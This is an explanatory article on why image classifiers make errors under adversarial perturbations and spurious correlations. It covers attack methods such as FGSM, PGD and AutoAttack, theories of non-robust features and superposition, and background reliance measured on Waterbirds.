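# Adversarial examples and spurious correlations in image classifiers: why errors persist under robustness training

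## What are adversarial examples and spurious correlations?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "ship". Adversarial examples and spurious correlations are two sources of error in these programs. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it even though the correct label has not changed. A spurious correlation is a statistical link in the training pictures between the label and something that does not make the label correct, such as the water behind a duck. A classifier that depends on the water will tend to mislabel an unaltered photograph of a duck in a field.

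The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading neural network of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a small change to each. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits this paper with first observing the effect, though Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, cite it alongside work by Biggio and colleagues from the same year.

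A well-known example of an error from a spurious correlation is a classifier failing to recognize a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial recognition service a picture of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. They then measured the problem with pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. Their classifier got 19.06% of the animal pictures wrong at locations it had seen in training and 41.04% wrong at new locations in the same region. Lighting also differs between locations, so the background is not the only possible cause. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trace the point about backgrounds to an earlier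 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016). Beery and colleagues added a controlled test, and *WildIng* (2026), which presents a model for wildlife images, still uses their data.

### What a classifier computes

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each between 0 and 255 (software usually rescales them to run from 0 to 1). A neural network combines these values with its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, to produce one score per class. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

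Training requires a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the average loss over the training images small. The training program first computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter grew slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps.

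An attacker can run the same calculation but hold the parameters fixed and treat the pixels as the variables. The gradient then shows how raising or lowering each pixel value would change the loss.

Most experiments in this field use one of two image collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). They fall into ten classes of equal size, six of animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four of vehicles. The commonly used version of ImageNet has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes (*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection*, 2016), and its classes are as specific as "sea snake" and "tennis ball". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that made ImageNet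 a standard benchmark.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

"Small change" needs a definition before anyone can test for it. A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make. In the formulation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, it contains every valid image whose distance from the original is at most ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how one measures distance. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the two common measures are

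‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, while the ℓ2 norm measures the overall length of the change. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set the budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Each budget allows some changes that the other excludes. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can move all 3,072 values at once by up to 8 brightness steps each. Moving them all by the full 8 steps gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, far over the ℓ2 budget. Under the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can move a single value by half the brightness range, which the ℓ∞ budget excludes, or move every value by a little over 2 steps. For ImageNet, the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The leaderboard assumes that the attacker knows the network completely, including its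 parameters.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack that testers have tried within the threat model. Checking every permitted change to every image is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so testers run attacks and count the images that the classifier still gets right. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

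### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label, which meant solving a slow optimisation problem for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the question round: they fixed the size of the change and asked which change of that size would raise the loss most. Their answer, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs a single gradient calculation:

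x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker computes that gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its sign. Suppose three pixel values are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, their gradient entries are +0.03, −0.40 and +0.001, and ε is 0.03. The altered values are 0.53, 0.17 and 0.83. The third value moves as far as the second, although it affects the loss far less, because an ℓ∞ budget limits only the largest change to any pixel value. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, gave to a photograph.

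If the loss rose in a straight line, FGSM would find the worst permitted change. In a deep network it usually bends, and the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the method's purpose was speed, not the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

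1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Wherever a value is now more than ε from the original, put it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

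If a pixel has a value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the budget is 8, any value from 92 to 108 is allowed. From a random start at 105, upward steps of 2 lead to 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. With an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change to the permitted length. The repeated steps make PGD a stronger attack than FGSM. On one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues measured an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. PGD remains arguably the most widely used gradient-based attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

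PGD can still fail badly. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice weakens the attack. The cross-entropy loss can cause a subtler failure. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant leaves the ranking of the classes, and therefore every answer, unchanged, but it pushes the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the network appears robust.

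Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The second uses the same procedure with a different loss, which takes the correct class's score minus the highest other score and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant therefore doesn't change the loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image by random search and uses no gradients. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 79.67% under the first attack alone and 40.22% under all four.

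They ran the suite on 49 published models and, for all but one, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases, and one model fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. The public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues dropped much less, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. RobustBench, which scores its entries with AutoAttack, is still the most widely used standard benchmark, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). Its scores are also upper bounds on robust accuracy, and if another attack reduces a model's accuracy further, the leaderboard lists the lower number.

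### Core features, spurious features and groups

With spurious correlations, the images are unaltered and the problem is which features the classifier uses. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that tend to appear with the object but are not part of it, such as the fingers in pictures of the class "band aid". A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data by using a spurious feature.

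Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, observe that if the task were to name the habitat, the water would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one. They also separate correlations that exist in the world, such as ducks spending time on water, from those that come from how the images were collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird photographs. Either kind of correlation can fail to hold under a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training and test images.

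To measure the damage, Sagawa and colleagues sort images into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of cut-out birds on new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. These are the majority groups, where the background agrees with the label. The exceptions form the minority groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has just 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier serves worst. With invented counts for 1,000 test images in the same proportions:

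| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 475 | 466 | 98.1% |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| Landbird on land (majority) | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 25 | 15 | 60.0% |
| All images | 1,000 | 961 | 96.1% |

The average is 96.1% and the worst-group accuracy is 40.0%. A program that ignored the bird and reported the background would score 95% on these images, with zero in both minority groups. Real results show a similar gap. In the study by Sagawa and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Papers on the subject now commonly report both numbers, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does. When that paper's experiments changed the mix of species inside a minority group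 of Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell noticeably. A good score therefore holds only for the groups that researchers chose to define, and for the make-up of those groups at the time.

### Two separate questions about a feature

Whether a small perturbation can change a feature is a separate question from whether the feature is core. Ilyas and colleagues define this kind of robustness formally. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they treat a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images, but a permitted perturbation can reverse its link to the label. For example,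 if the average is 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, it falls to −0.2 and the feature now tends to point to the wrong class. If the attacker can lower it by only 0.1, the feature stays useful. The same feature may therefore be robust under one limit on perturbation size and non-robust under a larger one.

Nothing in this definition refers to the object in the picture, so all four combinations are possible:

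| | A small perturbation easily changes it | A small perturbation hardly changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Core** | A cat's whiskers | The shape of a bird's body |
| **Spurious** | A faint pixel pattern that happens to go with one class in the dataset | The water behind a waterbird |

The left-hand column follows *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of real objects, such as whiskers, and contrasts these with patterns in the dataset that have no meaning for people. The table sorts features, so it does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some use no such feature and instead exploit quirks in one particular network's parameters.

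The bottom right-hand cell, for spurious features that withstand small perturbations, is the easiest to overlook because "spurious" can suggest "fragile". If a lake fills much of an image, an attacker would have to change large areas by tens of brightness steps to make it look like a forest, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows 8. A classifier that relied only on water could therefore keep its answer under every permitted perturbation and still label a gull in a car park a landbird. Singla and Feizi found such features in a network trained against perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 3. They asked crowd workers what the network's five most influential internal units for each of 232 ImageNet classes responded to. For 160 of the 1,160 units, most of the workers chose the background or a separate object.

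## Why can a change too small to see fool a classifier?

An early guess was that deep networks are extremely non-linear, so the predicted label can jump erratically between an image and its near neighbours. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks respond too linearly. Later explanations start from patterns in the training images, or from the way a network packs many features into a limited number of units. The explanations overlap a good deal, and none covers every adversarial example.

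### Many small changes add up

The linear explanation is easiest to see in a classifier that really is linear. With two classes, it multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds everything up and chooses the class from the sign of the total:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An attacker who changes each pixel value by δᵢ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the largest rise comes from giving every δᵢ the size ε and the sign of its weight, because all the terms are then positive:

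largest change in s = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · n · m

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. With ε = 8/255 and a mean absolute weight of m = 0.05, the score moves by (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.05 ≈ 4.8.

Suppose a coin toss decides the sign of each change. Most of the terms cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). If all the weights have the same size, that comes to (8/255) × 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 0.09. Both perturbations move every pixel value by 8 brightness steps, but the aligned one changes the score about 55 times as much.

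If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic formula, an image with a score of 2.4 gets a probability of 92% for its class. The aligned change lowers the score to −2.4 and the probability to 8%, while a typical random change leaves the probability between 91% and 92%. A tester could therefore try noisy copies of an image for a very long time without coming near the harmful direction. Training on noisy images helps little for the same reason. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 89.4% under FGSM for an ordinarily trained deep network. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

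For a linear classifier the argument is exact. The error rate of one that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after an aligned change of 0.25 to each pixel value. Deep networks are not linear as a whole, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit step by step along the FGSM direction, a deep network's class scores changed linearly over long stretches. They also tested an RBF network, whose units respond only near learned points. It still mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. RBF networks generalise too poorly to replace ordinary ones.

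*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this account. A network built from piecewise linear parts divides the space of images into regions and behaves linearly inside each one. If the linear account held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would share a region. Instead, they fell in different regions, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems a little strong, since a score can cross many regions with similar slopes and still rise steadily. But Ilyas and colleagues also point out that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Nor does the linear account explain why training would produce weights that respond so strongly to patterns nobody can see.

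### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas and colleagues argue that those patterns are non-robust features, which help the classifier on clean images but can be reversed by an attacker. Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, because the loss has no term for whether a feature survives an attack or whether a person would recognise it.

A simplified version of a model from Ilyas and colleagues, in which a classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of data, shows why accuracy alone can favour a fragile feature. In this version, a "visible" measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A "faint" measurement averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and varies independently. Either measurement alone gives the right class 84% of the time, and the best combination of the two gives it 92% of the time. To reach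 that accuracy, the combination must weight each measurement in proportion to its mean divided by its variance, which gives the visible one a weight of 1 and the faint one a weight of 10. If an attacker can move both measurements by 0.2, the faint one averages −0.1 where it should average +0.1, and the combination's accuracy drops to 44%. The visible measurement alone would still give 79%.

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They began with a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which each training image is attacked afresh against the current network. This should leave the network using mostly robust features. For each training image, say a ship, they recorded the network's activity in the last layer before the class scores. They then took another training image at random, adjusted its pixels over 1,000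 steps until it produced nearly the same activity, and labelled the result "ship". The random image's original contents have no link to that label, so only the features the robust network responds to should predict it. They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure starting from an ordinary network.

| How the network was trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
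|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without attacked images, yet it kept some robustness at an attack budget that reduced the ordinary network's robustness to zero. Changing the training data alone therefore removed part of the weakness.

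Much of the robustness did not carry over. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. The network trained on robustified images kept 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. According to the paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this kind of gap to mean that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. The 2026 paper offers a different reason. Most successful attacks on the new network at 8/255 exploited features that other networks trained on the same images had also learned, so robustifying the images had not stopped ordinary training from finding new non-robust features in them.

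The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They altered a picture of, for example, a dog, staying within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the original, until an ordinary network classified it as a frog. They then labeled it "frog". To a person, every picture in the resulting dataset is clear but has the wrong label. They trained a new network on this dataset and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. Guessing would give 10% accuracy, but the new network reached 63.3% when they had chosen the wrong labels at random and 43.7% when they had replaced each class with the next one in a fixed order, so that every dog was labeled "frog".

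The lower score is stronger evidence because the order was fixed. A network that learned what a dog looks like from those images would label every dog in the test set a frog. To reach 43.7%, the trained network had to learn the patterns that the attack added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of frogs.

### Objections and bugs

The journal Distill published several replies in August 2019. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that an attack towards "frog" also slightly shifts robust, frog-like features, and that a network can learn from this shift if the labels are otherwise random. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the images with random labels, but 6.81%, below chance, after training on those with the fixed order. His objection therefore weakens the 63.3% result but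 not the 43.7% result.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. He trained a network briefly, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace sees both this result and the original experiments as distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers, because the mistakes carry information about the network that made them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepts this description but says that it supports the conclusion of the original experiments. If an early network labels a horse on grass as a frog because of the green background, a network trained on that label can learn a cue that does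 help with real frogs. On this account, an attack that exploited no useful feature would pass on no such cue.

Nakkiran (2019) then built attacks of that sort in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. At each step, his method pushed an image towards the wrong class for one network while keeping ten other networks, trained the same way, on the correct class. With a budget of 8/255, these attacks fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, but produced the intended wrong class in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his own attacks, the new network learned nothing about the real classes, scoring 2.5% on the true labels, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

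Such "bugs" can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white and gave 10% of them the wrong label. An easy and very robust rule exists for this task. He trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels too. A change of 0.01, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. After a single pass through the training images, the same network had still been robust.

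Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing bugs will not remove the ones that do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* later measured how common each kind is. For each network it attacked, it trained four copies from different random starting points and measured how far an attack moved their average output. It divided this shift by the usual difference in output between clean images of the two classes, and counted an attack as a bug if the result was close to zero. At a budget of 1/255, 51.4% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network moved the copies' output by less than a twentieth of that difference. At 8/255, only 0.1% did. Evidently, attacks that exploit bugs need smaller changes, while PGD with the usual budget almost always finds features that the copies share.

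The same paper shows that fixing one weakness can leave the other unchanged. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network towards parameters whose loss stays low when they shift a little. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%, and raised robust accuracy at that budget from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for adversarially trained networks, and at 8/255 both networks got less than 1% of the images right. This fits the reply by Engstrom and colleagues well.

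*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of real objects. To test this, it took networks trained only on the mislabelled, attacked images and measured their accuracy on robustified images. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, these networks should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the network trained with random wrong labels scored 21% to 23%, but the one trained with the fixed order, which rules out Goh's leakage, scored only 11% to 14%. The evidence is stronger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11% and the fixed-order network scored 22% to 24%. So at least some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, and an attack that looks like noise may be altering traces of real objects. Entanglement would also help explain why ordinary training found non-robust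 features again in the robustified images.

### Features that share space

None of this says what happens inside the network when a feature flips. Superposition is a proposed mechanism. A layer with d units can represent d features without any overlap, by giving each its own direction at right angles to all the others. To represent more than d features, the network has to let some directions overlap. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, reading off feature j gives

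aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference. It stays small for ordinary images because they activate few features at once, so the network can learn a threshold that ignores it. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, an ordinary image that activates three of them at full strength adds 0.3 to the target's reading. An attacker who raises all 100 by just 0.1 adds 1.0, as if the target feature were fully present. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, applied to features inside the network instead of pixels.

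Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended a toy model by Elhage and colleagues (2022). Their networks compressed 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. The rarer each feature is, the less often two occur together, and the more features the network represents. Gorton and Lewis used this to control superposition, training 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They then attacked each network with a change of 10% of the average input's length and measured the reconstruction error. Networks with more features per hidden dimension were more vulnerable, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

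Nobody can count the features in a real image classifier directly, so for ResNet18, an ImageNet network, Gorton and Lewis counted the features found by a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a small number of active features from a long list. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD images 351. Interference would produce such a rise, but other effects of an unusual input might too. FGSM images, which also fool networks, activated only 128. Gorton and Lewis say their experiments cannot measure how much superposition contributes in real networks, because they had no way to change it there. They still consider it a major factor and take seriously the possibility that it is the primary one.

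Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make a narrower claim: superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. In their toy task, each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The true answer is therefore known after any perturbation. The network passes the input through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If W is the matrix that maps inputs to the hidden layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads classes j and k, the best ℓ2 attack from j to k is

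δ proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The attacks that PGD found closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. This match is nearly guaranteed in a linear network, because the formula is the gradient that PGD follows. A more informative test gave the hidden layer as many dimensions as there were classes. The network then kept the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

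They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. An attack that turns a truck into a car also shifts the scores for horse, ship and other classes. If interference causes these side effects, the overlaps between class directions in the last layer should predict them. With a two-dimensional layer for ten classes, the correlation between predicted and observed side effects was 0.89, although that network's clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16, so overlap between classes explained little of the pattern. In networks without a narrow layer, strengthening weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These measurements cover only the last layer, and features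 may interfere more in earlier ones.

### Attacks that carry over to other networks

An attack transfers if it also fools a network other than the one the attacker used to compute it. This lets an attacker prepare images on their own network without access to the target's parameters. Transfer is also useful for checking the explanations. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that separate, hastily written programs would be unlikely to share the same bug.

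On the linear account, networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a change in one direction should fool many of them and lead them to the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network for digits and tested the images on two simpler classifiers, one linear and one an RBF network. When the linear classifier and the deep network both got an image wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network and the deep network. Linear behaviour accounts for a good part of this transfer between models, though by their own assessment not all of it.

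If attacks alter useful features, then the more of those features a network learns, the more often attacks made on another network should fool it. Ilyas and colleagues used one ordinary network to make the fixed-order mislabelled images, then trained five network designs on them. Attacks made on the ordinary network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Nakkiran's attacks also fit this pattern, since they did not transfer and networks trained on them learned nothing useful.

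Entanglement also predicts that attacks computed on a slightly robust network should transfer better than those computed on an ordinary one, because two networks may recognise dogs by different small details, such as the texture of the nose or the fur, but share larger patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* found this effect on CIFAR-10. Transfer peaked when the source network had trained against ℓ2 changes of about 1/16, and was lower for source networks trained against much larger changes. The gain was greatest for attacks aimed at one particular wrong class, which hardly transferred from an ordinary network.

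Under superposition, transfer depends on whether two networks arrange their features in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their toy task by changing the correlations between inputs. With independent inputs, each training run arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, every run arranged them in nearly the same way and 98% transferred.

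These accounts are mostly compatible. Summing many small effects explains how a tiny perturbation can move a score a long way, useful but fragile patterns explain why training produces sensitive weights, and interference explains why features unrelated to the target class get involved. (A separate geometric account, based on the dimension of the set of images a network accepts as a class, matters mainly for attacks that succeed after adversarial training.) The accounts differ on where the fragility lies. Ilyas and colleagues place it largely in the data. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that decide the class. Transfer rates cannot settle this, because on both views networks trained on the same images share weaknesses. A decisive experiment would change the amount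 of superposition throughout a full-size classifier while keeping the images fixed. So far, Stevinson and colleagues have changed it directly only in the layer before the class scores.

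## Why do classifiers rely on backgrounds and textures?

The average loss that ordinary training lowers depends only on the probability of the correct label, and not on which part of the picture the evidence came from. Any cue that goes with the label can therefore lower it. If the background agrees with the label in 95% of the images, the average splits into two parts:

average loss = 0.95 × (mean loss where the background agrees) + 0.05 × (mean loss where it does not)

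An improvement in the mean loss on the majority images counts 19 times as much as the same improvement on the exceptions.

### A background that agrees 95% of the time

In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, the background matches the label in 950. The bird always matches the label, but the network learns to recognise water and forest before it learns the shapes of birds. Before training, it gives each class a probability of 50%, so the loss is 0.69 on every picture. If it uses only the background, it minimises its average loss by giving a probability of 95% to the class that the background suggests. The loss is then about 0.05 on the 950 pictures where the background matches the label and 3.0 on the other 50. The average is 0.20, less than a third of the initial loss.

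Learning the background also slows down learning about the bird. With the cross-entropy loss, each picture pushes the network towards a helpful feature with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct class. Before training, every picture pushes with a strength of 0.5. Once the network has learned the background, the average push towards the bird's features is

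0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

which is less than a fifth of what it was. The 50 exceptions supply half of that push, and a large network can lower the loss on 50 pictures by memorising them. That does nothing for a new picture of a duck in a forest.

Sagawa and colleagues' results on Waterbirds fit this account. After one pass through the training images, an ordinarily trained network averaged 93.8% accuracy but reached only 6.7% on its worst group. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but still only 60.0% of the worst test group. The background may not be the only cause, because waterbirds are also the rarer class. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 1,113 of them among the 4,795 training images, an imbalance that could bias the network toward "landbird" on ambiguous images, whatever the background.

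### Simplicity bias

The worked case assumed that the background is easier to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied what networks do when several features predict the label but some are simpler than others. Standard training tends to find simple rules, which is called simplicity bias. To tell white swans from bears, for example, a classifier could use colour, which is simple but fails on polar bears, or shape, which is more complex but almost always right.

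One experiment tested which features a trained network uses, with artificial data in which each example is a list of numbers. One number is a simple feature, since a single cut-off separates the two classes. The others are complex features, along which the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so a classifier needs four or six cut-offs. The researchers shuffled a feature's values across the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature left the network doing no better than chance, while shuffling all the complex ones did not change its answers, even with 249 complex features and one simple one.

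Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature so that a classifier using it alone could reach at most 95% accuracy, while any one of the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks scored 94% to 95% on test data and still ignored the complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. The networks were therefore able to learn the more accurate rule, but did not when the simple feature was present.

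In an experiment with images, Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time without it. This links simplicity bias to adversarial examples, because an attacker needs to change only the feature that the network uses. When a single perturbation was computed to fool one of these networks on many images, 99.3% of it fell on the digit. In the experiments on artificial data, adversarially trained networks combined several simple features where these existed, but still ignored the complex ones.

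Shah and colleagues conjecture that their findings extend to ordinary photographs and that spurious features are usually the simple ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They define features rigorously for networks with a single hidden layer and show that these networks have the bias. The bias looks less extreme on Waterbirds, because a network that ignored the bird completely would score far below 60% on its worst group.

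### Measuring the use of backgrounds

Waterbirds lets researchers control the strength of one known correlation, between the type of bird and the background. The backgrounds show either water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so the groups that are rare in training are large enough to measure. Because the designers chose the 95% match between bird and background in the training set, results on Waterbirds provide little evidence of how much networks use backgrounds in an ordinary image collection.

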